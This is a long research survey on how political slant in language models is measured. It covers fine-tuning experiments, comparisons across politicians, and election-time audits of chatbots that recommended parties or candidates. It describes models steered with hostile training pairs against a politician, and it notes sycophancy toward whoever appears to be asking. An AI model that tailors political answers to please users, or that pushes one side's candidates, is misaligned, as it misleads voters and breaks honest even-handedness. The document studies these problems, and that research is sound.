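One possible reference point for neutrality is the midpoint between the main parties. It is easy to understand and treats both parties as legitimate, but it shifts whenever a party changes its position, and it is hard to define in a country with ten parties. The midpoint also may not be a balanced answer. On legalising same-sex marriage, Röttger and colleagues report a score of about 0.9 for Democratic voters and -0.24 for Republican voters. The midpoint is about 0.33, so a model with that score would write in favour of legalisation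 more often than against it.

Public opinion has a stronger democratic justification as a baseline than the midpoint between the parties, because it includes people who support neither. The two baselines can give different results. Aldahoul and colleagues place the median voter at about 0.30 on a scale where the average strong Democrat is at 0 and the average strong Republican is at 1. A model at 0.40 would be left of the party midpoint of 0.50 but right of the median voter.

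Researchers can also ask the public to judge a model's answers directly. Harrison (2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers on contentious topics. Agreement across party lines is good evidence that users notice a slant. But a majority can be wrong about a fact, and a model that followed public opinion would then repeat the error.

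Expert consensus is the better standard for factual questions. An answer on whether vaccines cause autism, for example, should follow the experts rather than fall halfway between them and their critics. The US government also appealed to accuracy in a July 2025 executive order that bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (Fortune, 2025). But experts can't settle questions of value, such as how much inequality is acceptable, and critics may doubt experts' judgement when most experts share one political outlook.

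The fourth candidate is equal treatment, which both developers use in some form. An evaluator can check whether a model helps both sides of the abortion debate equally well without deciding which side is correct. But someone still has to decide which requests are true counterparts and which views deserve equal help. Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for "most viewpoints", which leaves room for exceptions.

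Lerner and Yvon test for equal treatment by comparing the probabilities that models assign to parties' own texts. They use perplexity, which is lower when a text is easier for the model to predict. Using party manifestos in ten languages, they ranked five party families from 0 (hardest to predict) to 4 (easiest). Equal treatment would give each family an average of 2.0, but for every model, social democrats averaged at least 3.0 and nationalist parties no more than 0.8. This does not show that the models are biased against nationalism, because a text can also be hard to predict if its vocabulary is unusual.

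Perplexity may also miss slant introduced by fine-tuning. Lerner and Yvon found a correlation of 0.99 between parties' perplexities before and after instruction tuning on European Parliament texts. Yet Aldahoul and colleagues found that instruction tuning moved all three model families they compared clearly to the left on survey questions.

For everyday use, it makes sense to judge a model's factual claims against expert consensus, and its responses to requests for arguments by whether they treat each side equally. Party positions and public opinion are more useful for describing a model's political position than for deciding what it should be.

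### Testing a model before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by testing a model before and after fine-tuning, because they can measure how far it has moved without agreeing on what counts as neutral. Graham and colleagues used repeated answers to each prompt to measure the shift from the baseline, then averaged the shifts within each topic. The test should cover the trained topic, closely related topics and some that seem unrelated.

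A control copy, fine-tuned without the partisan text, is essential because fine-tuning on non-political text can also change a model's scores. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* fine-tuned four models on political and non-political datasets for four kinds of task, such as summarisation. Social scores changed significantly in 15 of 16 cases with non-political data and in 13 of 16 with political data. Economic scores changed significantly in 11 of 16 cases with each. These counts ignore the size and direction of the changes, so partisan text could still have a distinct effect. Graham and colleagues used a control even closer to the partisan versions, made up of balanced answers to the same economics questions.

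Detecting a small shift in slant requires many answers. If every answer is scored as either left (-1) or right (1) and the model is evenly split, the average score from 100 independent answers has a standard error of 0.10, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.14. Detecting a shift of 0.10 with 80 percent probability would take nearly 1,600 answers before fine-tuning and as many after. The answers should come from many different questions, because if a few questions were repeated hundreds of times, the result would still depend on which ones the researchers chose.

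The questions should come in several wordings and in the languages users will speak, and most should not tell the model to take a side. Besides forced-choice questions, the evaluation should include writing tasks and paired prompts, which can show whether users would notice a change. It should also separately compare refusals before and after fine-tuning. In the compass study, some fine-tuned models could not answer every question, and the researchers discarded those tests. If partisan training made a model refuse one side's requests, discarding incomplete tests could remove the evidence.

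More than one judge model should score the written answers. Graham and colleagues used judges from four companies. They also checked that fine-tuning changed the models' accuracy on school-level maths problems by no more than one percentage point, which makes it less likely that general damage to the model caused the political shift.

The results should include every topic's score. If Model B in the table above were the original and Model A the fine-tuned version, training would have moved the model's answers on policing 0.9 to the right and those on health care 0.4 to the left. But the mean would have moved from -0.2 to 0, making the model seem more neutral.

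## Comparing how a model treats different politicians

The same score for two politicians can reflect opposite changes in a model. Before any steering, Alpaca 7B gave negative answers to 35.5 percent of Yan and colleagues' requests about Donald Trump and to none of their requests about Joe Biden. If a fine-tuned version scored 20 percent for both, its rate of negative answers would have risen by 20 percentage points for Biden and fallen by 15.5 for Trump.

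### From one score to a change in the gap

Raw sentiment here is the share of answers about a politician that are negative. The gap is Biden's share minus Trump's, so a positive gap means the model answers negatively about Biden more often than about Trump. The change in the gap is the gap after fine-tuning minus the gap before.

| Alpaca 7B | Biden, negative answers | Trump, negative answers | Gap | Change in the gap |
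|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0% | 35.5% | -35.5 | |
| After 26 hostile pairs about Biden | 26% | 36% (assumed) | -10 | +25.5 |
| After 520 hostile pairs about Biden | 44.5% | 36% | +8.5 | +44 |
| Invented case | 20% | 55.5% | -35.5 | 0 |

The raw percentages are Yan and colleagues' results, except for the assumed figure and the invented case. Training on 26 hostile pairs moved the model 25.5 points against Biden relative to Trump. The model is still harsher on Trump, however, so someone who saw only the finished model would call it biased against him. In the invented case, Biden's and Trump's raw scores both rise by 20 points, so the model has become more negative about both men and the gap between them is unchanged. Biden's score alone would make this look like steering.

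The change in the gap is also the most reliable of these results. With 200 answers about each man, the final gap of 8.5 points has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance. The change of 44 points has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is clearly not due to chance.

Part of the gap before training may come from the test requests. ChatGPT wrote a separate set for each person, and the set about Trump may have contained more questions about impeachments and lawsuits. This matters much less for the change in the gap, because the same requests were used before and after training. The comparison also requires that training not change how the model treats the other politician. Hostility to Biden hardly spread to Trump, but if it had, the change in the gap would have understated the effect.

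### Scores for hundreds of public figures

When a comparison uses only two politicians, a scandal involving one of them can account for the whole gap in how a model treats them. Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* covered 290 public figures: US presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, and political leaders of Western countries. Each model answered 15 requests about each figure, for a total of 4,350 texts per model. The requests were drawn at random from a list of neutral templates, such as a request for the most important facts about the person. GPT-4o mini labeled the sentiment of each text as negative (-1), neutral (0) or positive (1), and Rozado then grouped the figures by their politics and averaged the labels for each group.

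The 20 chat models used a warmer tone toward left-of-centre figures. Base models did too, but the difference was much smaller. Post-training may widen this gap or only make an existing gap easier to detect.

Averaging over many people reduces the influence of any one scandal, but it doesn't correct for overall differences between the two groups. For example, the right-of-centre figures on the list might include more people with criminal convictions. Rozado describes no adjustment for record, office or press coverage. The judge may also have contributed to the gap, since Elbouanani and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini rates right-authoritarian politicians more negatively even in otherwise identical sentences.

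Comparing how several models describe the same person avoids the problem that politicians have different records. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) did this with 19 models and 3,991 political figures, all prominent enough to have a Wikipedia summary in each of the six official UN languages. The researchers asked each model, in the languages it supported, to "tell me about" the person. In a new conversation, the same model read the description and rated on a five-point scale how favorably its writer probably viewed the person.

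The results differed by language and by the country where the model was made. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with equality, inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok was relatively more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini.

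When two models describe the same person differently, the person's record can't explain the difference. However, each model judged its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from the judging, which using a single judge would have ruled out. Buyl and colleagues' results show which models disagree about a person, but not which description is fairest. They also decline to call any of the models biased, because they regard neutrality as culturally and ideologically defined.

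Models don't necessarily favour their own country's leaders. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) found no statistically significant tendency to do so, and Alibaba's Qwen didn't appear unduly favourable to Chinese leaders. This may conflict less than it seems to with Buyl and colleagues' findings, because their sharpest contrast combined the model's country with its language, and many of the people involved were dissidents or foreign leaders.

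A pattern found in one country may not hold in another. In *Beyond Western Politics* (2025), GPT-4o chose only good qualities for Democrats and only bad ones for Republicans, but it chose good and bad qualities equally often for the BJP, India's governing party.

### Record, coverage or slant

A model may describe one politician more negatively than another for several reasons, and a sentiment score doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose a model is twice as negative about Governor Hale as about Governor Ortiz, two invented politicians. A court may have convicted Hale of taking bribes, which an accurate summary has to include. National newspapers may have written far more about Hale's failures than about similar failures by Ortiz, and the model may be repeating that balance from its training text. The model may also have learned from partisan fine-tuning to disparage Hale's party. All three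 can be true at once.

Press coverage is the hardest of these to classify. A model that repeats lopsided coverage is slanted to a reader, even if no developer intended it, but coverage is sometimes lopsided because there was more to report. The office a politician held and how long ago they left it also matter. Voters blame presidents, but rarely senators, for inflation and wars, and writers may be kinder to someone who left office decades ago.

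Researchers could adjust for such differences with a regression that predicts sentiment from party, office, years since leaving office, criminal convictions and the tone of press coverage. The party term would then estimate how sentiment differs between otherwise similar politicians from different parties. Including press tone removes any slant that the model learned from the press, but leaving it out can make deserved criticism look like slant. It would be sensible to publish both estimates and treat the difference between them as uncertainty.

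Differences between politicians' real records are a much smaller problem in fine-tuning experiments. Biden's record was the same before and after Alpaca's training, so it can't explain the change in the gap in treatment. The problem remains when the training text contains facts that are new to the model. For example, an accurate report of a politician's bribery conviction could make the model's answers about that politician both harsher and more accurate.

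### Matched pairs

Comparing politicians with similar careers is another way to reduce differences in their records. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, assembled 50 pairs of counterparts from American and Western politics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They used five templates to ask models to write about how good, bad, right or wrong each politician was, which produced 1,000 pairs of requests.

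The paper scores the answers in two ways. For Sentiment Consistency, a judge model checks both answers together for uneven use of 38 techniques, such as loaded words or doubts raised about only one side. It rates the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For Helpfulness Consistency, the judge rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful.

Either measure is easy to satisfy on its own. A model that hedges about every politician will keep a consistent tone without helping anyone. A model that argues whatever the user wants will help both sides, but its language may still be fairer to one of them. When Phan and colleagues used a system prompt to ask Claude Opus 4.7 to be even-handed, its Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but its Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent.

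Despite its name, Helpfulness Consistency measures how helpful a model is on average, not whether it helps both sides equally. A model that fully helped with every request about Democrats and refused every request about Republicans would score 50 percent, the same as a model that was partially helpful to both. Separate averages for each side would reveal the difference.

Only four of the 50 pairs consist of two elected politicians, and they match to varying degrees:

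- Obama and Reagan both served two terms as president, but Reagan left office in 1989 and Obama in 2017.
- Elizabeth Warren and Ted Cruz both entered the Senate in 2013 and later ran for president.
- Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Marjorie Taylor Greene both won seats in the House, but the House removed Greene from her committees in 2021.
- Bernie Sanders has never been president, while Trump has won the presidency twice, and a New York jury convicted him in 2024.

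Choosing well-matched politicians reduces the problem of different records but does not remove it. An accurate model asked to criticise Greene can mention the committee vote, which has no counterpart for Ocasio-Cortez. The judge might count such an answer as biased, because the list of 38 techniques includes an uneven ratio of positive to negative points. The list also includes false balance, which could count against an answer that treats the two records as equal, so the judge has to decide which technique applies.

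### The same sentence with a different name

Swapping names gives a more controlled comparison, because everything else in the text stays the same. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, inserted the names of 984 politicians into machine-written sentences and had 16 open models classify them. One sentence reports that financial disclosures revealed undisclosed business ties, and its correct label is "conflict of interest" whichever politician is named.

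For each sentence, a model's probabilities for the possible labels give a score s, which is higher when the model leans toward favourable labels. The standardized score is (s - μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of s over all the names. A politician's overall score is the average of these standardized scores over all the sentences and tasks. Across all models and languages, Biden scored 0.37 and Trump -0.87, the lowest of any politician.

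Those numbers measure how unusual a name's effect is rather than its size. If scores for a sentence average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a result of -0.87 means a score of about 0.48. An effect this small could be consistent and still make little difference to a user.

The gap also depends on the task. Right-wing and far-right politicians scored lower overall, but when the models judged leadership, far-right politicians scored slightly higher than the others. Women scored higher than men on average, so comparing Warren with Cruz mixes the effects of sex and party.

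The paper warns that its scores may reflect knowledge of the world instead of unfairness. The test's rules require a model to ignore what it knows about Trump, since the sentence contains all the evidence it needs. Outside a test, background knowledge can be relevant, as when a reader who knows that a politician has broken several promises reasonably doubts the next one.

### The same statement from a different speaker

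A model's reaction to a politician's statement can depend much more on the content than on the politician's name. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) used 1,075 posts on X by the leaders of Spain's three main parties: Pedro Sánchez on the centre-left, Alberto Núñez Feijóo on the centre-right and Santiago Abascal on the radical right. An OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, played people with various values and backgrounds and reacted to every post four times, once with no author named and once under each leader's name. Reactions were on a scale from -1 (reject) to 1 (support).

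Without names, the model's support averaged 0.47 for Sánchez's own posts and -0.35 for Abascal's, a gap of 0.82. On identical posts, adding Sánchez's name lowered support by 0.10 and adding Abascal's lowered it by 0.19, a gap of 0.09. Comparing reactions to the leaders' signed posts would have combined the effects of content and name. The 0.82 gap may also include some reaction to the author, since the model could have recognised Abascal's style or positions.

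Naming any of the three leaders lowered support, so a drop after naming one of them isn't evidence of bias against that leader. Tests with party names also need to compare several parties. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Mistral 7B became much less likely to support a motion when the prompt attributed it to almost any Norwegian party. Testing only one of these parties could have made this general reaction look like bias against that party.

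Some swaps also produce statements that the named person would never make. For example, a post that speaks for the government fits Sánchez but neither of his opponents. A keyword check flagged 46 percent of the posts as implausible under at least one name, and the penalties were largest for implausible combinations of post and name. Yeste and colleagues caution that these posts also differed in content, so the mismatch may not have caused the larger penalties.

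In *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85 percent to 0 when the prompt attributed the statement to "a person from China". The model's output gave the reason that a Chinese person would be expected to share the government's position. The model seems to have rated how well the statement fit the speaker rather than the statement itself.

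A test can avoid most of this problem by attributing the same action to both politicians, as long as either could plausibly have taken it. For example, one prompt could say that Biden arrived two days late at a flooded town, another could say the same of Trump, and both could ask for a short news report. If the model describes one man as "delayed" and the other as "indifferent", the difference can't come from the action, but it may still come from training data about how each man handled earlier disasters.

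### Invented politicians

Researchers can choose an invented politician's record, so they could give two invented senators the same votes, offices and scandals and change only the party. If the model is harsher on the Republican, it is reacting to the party label. But this doesn't show how the model treats Trump, because any hostility to him may be separate from its view of his party.

Even invented names carry associations. In Elbouanani and colleagues' earlier test, most of the political differences disappeared when invented names replaced the real ones. *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, from the researchers' institute, CEA-List, reports that the bias fell by half. Women still scored slightly higher than men, and Russian and other non-Western names tended to score lower. An experiment with invented politicians should therefore give each name to both parties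 equally often.

### Raters from both parties

People can judge the tone of an answer, but their own politics may affect their judgement. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* cites an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans agreed more with the same politically harmless sayings when they believed a politician from their own party had said them. Raters drawn mostly from one party could therefore mistake fair criticism of their own leader for an attack.

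It is better to use equal numbers of Democratic and Republican raters, and researchers should publish each party's ratings separately. If both groups find the answers about Trump harsher than those about another politician, that is good evidence of a difference in tone. If each group thinks the model is harsher on its own side, the ratings may average out to zero and hide the disagreement. Even if all the raters agree on the tone, their ratings don't show whether the politician's record justifies it.

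Opinion polls are no substitute, since popularity isn't a measure of conduct. Their results also vary. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared models' predictions of how favourably Americans viewed Trump and Kamala Harris with polls from the 2024 campaign. The models consistently overestimated Harris's favourability. They underestimated Trump's compared with the Quinnipiac and Gallup polls, but overestimated it compared with those from Ipsos, ABC-Ipsos and CNN.

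### Knowledge cut-off dates

A model's responses about a politician usually don't reflect events after its knowledge cut-off, the date when its training text ends. The model in the Spanish experiment has a cut-off of June 2024. Yeste and colleagues compared how its simulated audience ranked the three leaders with 48 monthly surveys of Spanish voters. Among right-wing voters, the ranking matched every survey up to December 2024 but only 4 of the 20 after that, as those voters came to view Abascal more favourably. The timing is consistent with the cut-off being the cause, but the comparison can't prove it.

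An old training cut-off can leave a model with more information about one politician than another. Training text that ends in June 2024 covers most of Biden's presidency, but not his withdrawal from the race that July or Trump's second term. Researchers can limit the problem by asking only about events before the cut-off. When they compare a model before and after fine-tuning, both versions normally have the same cut-off, unless the partisan text describes later events.

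### When a score has no room to move

One possible correction for unequal starting points is to divide the change by the room that was left on the scale:

(score after - score before) / (highest possible score - score before)

The share of negative answers about Biden rose from 0 to 44.5 percent. If every answer could be negative, that is 44.5 percent of the possible increase, and an equally strong effect on Trump would raise his share by 28.7 points from 35.5 percent. But some requests ask for plain facts or praise, so the real maximum is lower. If it were 50 percent, Biden's share would have risen by 89 percent of the possible increase, and the equivalent rise for Trump would be only 12.9 points.

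The correction therefore depends heavily on a limit that nobody has measured. It is also useless when both scores reach the end of the scale. Bowen and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4 came close to the maximum score against Biden. If the same training about Trump also produced the maximum score, the two results would look equal even if the model had needed far fewer hostile examples for one politician than for the other. Testing several smaller training sets for each politician would show how quickly each score rises before it reaches the maximum.

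## Slant in the chatbots people use

In a fine-tuning experiment, researchers know what they added to the model, but people outside OpenAI or xAI can study those companies' chatbots only by testing their answers, which is called an audit. Several teams ran audits around the 2026 elections in Sweden, the United States and Spain. Their findings range from mostly balanced texts to one model naming the same party's candidates in three-quarters of its answers.

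### Essays, posts and short answers

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit, tested six models on ordinary writing tasks in Swedish before Sweden's September election. The researchers took 97 policy propositions from online voting-advice tools, added 10 of their own, and combined them with 77 tasks from IssueBench, such as writing a speech or an Instagram caption. Each combination had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, for a total of 148,302 requests across the six models.

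Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled every text, and the researchers converted the labels into scores from -2 (only against the proposition) to 2 (only for it). Of Grok 4.3's 77 texts on introducing a third legal gender, 12 were mainly in favour, 25 were balanced, 37 were mainly against and 3 were refusals. Its average score was -0.46. The table compares Grok with the other models on this and other neutrally worded propositions.

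| Proposition | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Health and education staff must report undocumented migrants | 1.22 | -0.03 |
| Sweden should introduce a third legal gender | -0.46 | 0.83 |
| Sweden should repeal the Gender Recognition Act | 1.92 | 0.79 |
| Courts should be able to send children to prison | 1.40 | 0.63 |
| Teenagers should be eligible for life sentences | 1.07 | 0.36 |

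The other five models scored as favouring life sentences for teenagers, which is a reason to be careful with these scores. The paper's example of a neutral request is for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and most people would respond by writing in favour. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any neutrally worded proposition.

Grok was the most likely model to support whatever proposition it was writing about. On 50 of the 107 propositions, at least half of its texts gave only arguments in favour. This tendency may explain part of its high scores on deportation and prison, but not its opposition to a third legal gender. Grok was also further from the Left Party than any other model, and closer to the nationalist Sweden Democrats, whereas a general tendency to agree should have brought it closer to the Left Party on left-wing propositions.

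All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, the main centre-left party, although Grok was almost exactly as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

The distance measure also favours parties with mild positions. Bruinsma and colleagues coded every party as 1 or 2 points for or against each proposition, never 0, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would be nearest to the party with the fewest strong views. A model's place in the middle of Swedish politics may therefore reflect balanced writing more than centrist opinions. This applies especially to OpenAI's model, whose texts were mostly balanced on 77 propositions. People have also not yet checked Gemini's labels.

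OpenAI did much worse in a *Washington Post* test of short answers. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reused questions from the study of perceived slant that Harrison described, in which Americans saw nearly all models as left-leaning on 18 of 30 questions. The *Post* limited each answer to 30 words, and a reporter marked whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

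OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, including arguments for abolishing the electoral college. Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones.

The test also included Arya, a model from the right-wing social network Gab, which advertises it as "built with Christian values and conservative principles". Half of Arya's answers were purely left-leaning, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Schaul reports that left-leaning arguments were 12 times as common as right-leaning ones. The exact ratio means little because the test had so few questions, and it may come from about a dozen left-leaning answers and a single right-leaning one. Still, a model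 that reliably argued for conservative positions would not have produced so many more left-leaning arguments than right-leaning ones.

OpenAI and Google told the *Post* that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context. Gemini presented both sides within the 30-word limit, so the limit doesn't force one-sided answers. But it may well change the answers of a model that usually adds the other side in a later paragraph.

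### Questions about whom to vote for

The most partisan results come from a test that made models choose a candidate. On 21 October, the research group Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor, three times per race. Each request named only the race and told the model to pick one candidate without hedging. Both models could search the web. The next table gives the counts that a Taiwanese news report, *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), took from Convovo's published data.

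| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Democrat or Republican named | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Share of those for the favoured party | 97.4% Democratic | 91.7% Republican |
| Share of all answers for the favoured party | 75.3% | 66.2% |

The figures of 97 and 92 percent exclude refusals and answers naming other candidates. With these included, GPT still named the Democrat in three-quarters of its answers, and Grok named the Republican in two-thirds. Neither model can simply have picked the likely winner, because each party wins many of these seats.

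The percentages show how often a model picks a party but not how strongly it favours that party, because even a slight preference can produce the same choice every time. Small changes in wording can also change forced answers, as they did on the political compass test.

According to 林, OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch in reply that tests through the developer interface, which programmers use to send requests to a model, do not represent the experience of using ChatGPT. Convovo itself found that the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. The objection is fair for people who use the apps, but companies also build products on the developer interface, and their customers could see answers like the ones Convovo collected.

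*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) includes a test of the ChatGPT app in users' own accounts. In the last four days before the midterms, 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent questions for them. One question was whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living mattered most to the user. The extension sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off.

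Two judge models rated the answers from -3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on.

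The average hides some large differences. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the answer with memory off was rated 0, while the answer with memory on recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated -3. ChatGPT's answers vary even when the memory setting stays the same, so the researchers used two answers per setting, and the difference in a single pair like this one could be partly due to chance. They describe their analysis as preliminary.

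Direct recommendations were more common in Spain. Before the general election on 29 November, researchers at the Open University of Catalonia and the firm Science4Insights asked six assistants 61 questions, such as which party handles immigration best, in four languages. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that 10.2 percent of the 1,464 answers recommended a party. Grok recommended one in 40.6 percent of its answers, ChatGPT in 14.3 percent, and Claude and Gemini in less than 1 percent.

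The Socialists received the most recommendations, at 23.6 percent, followed by the left-wing Sumar at 16.1 percent and the centre-right People's Party at 15.7 percent. These percentages mostly reflect Grok's answers, which made up about 99 of the 149 that named a party. Grok recommended the Socialists and the People's Party about equally often, at around 20 percent each, while ChatGPT chose the Socialists nearly half the time.

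The same researchers had run the test in January, when ChatGPT recommended a party in 43 percent of its answers. They found that the People's Party and the radical-right Vox did better in November than in January. Some of that change must come from ChatGPT making fewer recommendations and Grok slightly more, though one of the researchers, Ferran Lalueza, says Grok does not explain all of it.

### Why the results seem to conflict

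OpenAI's models came out mostly balanced in the Swedish audit, strongly left-leaning in the *Post*'s test and heavily Democratic in Convovo's. All three results can be true, because the researchers used different models and asked them to do different things. A model can present both sides in a long essay, drop one when limited to 30 words, and name a Democrat when the user forbids it to stay neutral.

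The same explanation partly accounts for the gap between Convovo's results and Princeton's. Princeton's participants asked for advice without forbidding an even-handed reply, and they used an app with its own instructions and tools. The two studies are not enough to tell how much each difference contributed, because no one put Convovo's exact question to the 160 accounts.

Research on other subjects supports OpenAI's point that the app and the developer interface differ. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compared ChatGPT's answers to health questions with those from the developer interface and found significant differences, even without memory or earlier conversation. Several of these differences reversed direction when OpenAI replaced the underlying model, so researchers can't use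 a fixed correction to convert developer-interface scores into app scores.

Web search may matter even more. In a second version of the test, Convovo switched search off and listed the candidates' names and parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in only 43. Because Convovo made both changes at once, the lack of search may not explain Grok's refusals. Seeing the party labels may have made Grok more likely to treat the request as political and refuse it. Repeating the test with the same list and search on would show which explanation is right.

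Grok's recommendations also differed by country. It mostly chose Republicans in the United States but divided its Spanish recommendations between left and right. Its slant could be tied to American parties and politicians rather than to conservative positions in general. However, Grok was also more conservative than the other models on Swedish migration policy, which counts against a purely American slant. The Spanish questions were about who handles an issue best, and a forced choice between Spanish candidates might have produced a more one-sided result.

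Models also change quickly, as ChatGPT's fall from 43 to 14 percent shows. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that companies make many updates without announcing them, so the same product name may refer to different systems a few weeks apart.

### Separating the possible causes

A chatbot's slanted answer can come from its pretraining text, fine-tuning (here meaning all training after pretraining), the developer's standing instructions, web pages it has just retrieved, or stored information about the user. An ordinary audit measures the combined effect of these sources. To isolate one source, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same.

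| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Two models trained from scratch on different text, with identical later training |
| Fine-tuning | One model before and after fine-tuning, with no search, memory or standing instructions |
| Standing instructions | One model with and without the instructions |
| Web sources | One model answering the same question from different sets of pages |
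| User memory | One account with memory on and off |

The Princeton audit made the last of these comparisons. Its control condition still included some personal information, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even when memory is off. The 0.10 figure is therefore the effect of memory alone, and the total effect of personal information could be larger.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) randomly assigned a political identity to the simulated user in 7,500 conversations with six systems. The topics included abortion, climate change and whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Every system adapted its answers about pizza to the user, so the paper concludes that restraint on political topics comes from the developers' choices rather than an inability to adapt.

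Researchers may influence the answers they collect even when they reveal nothing about themselves. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a model's score partly reflects sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, toward whoever appears to be asking. If academics ask most of the questionnaire-style questions in the training text, a model may answer such questions in a way that would please an academic. Randomly assigning identities to the questioner helps because it shows how much the answers change with the person asking.

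*Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) recorded the web sources five models used for information about 35 Senate races over the 18 days before the election. Most pairs of models shared fewer than one in ten sources when they answered the same question on the same day. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government sites and almost a fifth to candidates' own sites, while more than half of Claude's were to news. Such differences could lead two models with identical political training to give different answers.

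But counting sources doesn't show how they affect the answers. A direct test would be to give every model the same pages, and then give one model several different sets. In an audit of party recommendations in Japan, Miyazaki and Hall included a version of Grok 4.1 Fast that could search only the web, which makes it possible to vary the sources without changing the underlying model.

Outsiders can add instructions to a model but usually can't remove the developer's. Convovo gave Grok no standing instructions, but each request contained about 1,240 extra input tokens that the researchers could not read or delete. These tokens may only explain how to use the search tool, or they may also include guidance on politics, which would lead to very different conclusions about Grok's training.

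The *Post* tested Gab's chatbot, Arya, through the developer interface and sent its own instructions about length and style. If Gab puts its conservative principles mainly in the instructions inside its own app, the test may have left them out. If Gab put them in the weights through fine-tuning, the training did not affect Arya's answers to most of these questions. Asking the same questions in Gab's app would help show which explanation is right.

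The effects of pretraining and fine-tuning are hardest to separate in commercial models, because doing so requires comparing copies saved at different stages of training. For Grok and ChatGPT, only the companies have those copies. Open models allow the comparison, and Rozado found a smaller political gap in open base models than in open chat models.

### What is known about Grok

Grok is the best case for these questions because its owner, Elon Musk, has said what he wants from it. He announced a plan to retrain it in June 2025, and a shift to the right since then would be consistent with that plan.

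Early evidence, however, suggested that Grok leaned left. Among models released by late summer 2025, Americans rated Grok as the most left-leaning, according to *AI's Political Architecture*. In November 2025, the conservative site PJ Media complained in *Grok recommends voting Democrat when given sample ballots* that Grok had advised a "yes" vote on Proposition 50, a California redistricting measure. That was one writer's experience, but Grok 4.1 Fast also gave more liberal than conservative answers in the test on real conversations described earlier.

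By June 2026, Grok gave the most right-leaning answers in the *Post*'s test, which used questions from the 2025 study. The study's results and the *Post*'s are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, though the *Post* asked for shorter answers and had a reporter rate them instead of thousands of people. The Swedish results for Grok 4.3 and the American results for Grok 4.7 then point further to the right, but they come from entirely different tests.

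Two other studies support the view that Grok changed. Brookings found that, of seven chatbots, only Grok had clearly shifted with politics in Washington, while the others had changed little. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* gave two Grok releases the same test and found that their political behaviour differed, including in when they engaged with a question at all.

It is well established that Grok's political answers differ between versions, and they have probably moved to the right. Any explanation of the cause is an inference. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers on the Swedish audit, says in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that Grok's texts contain more of the values Musk has said he wants. This match with Musk's wishes makes deliberate steering plausible, but it doesn't show whether xAI used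 new pretraining text, fine-tuning or instructions.

Conservative news sources are a less likely explanation for Grok's Republican choices, because Miyazaki and Thompson found that the news outlet it used most was the *New York Times*. However, their question was more open than Convovo's, so Grok may have searched differently when it had to pick a candidate. User memory is also a less likely explanation for Convovo's result, since separate requests through the developer interface normally carry no history.

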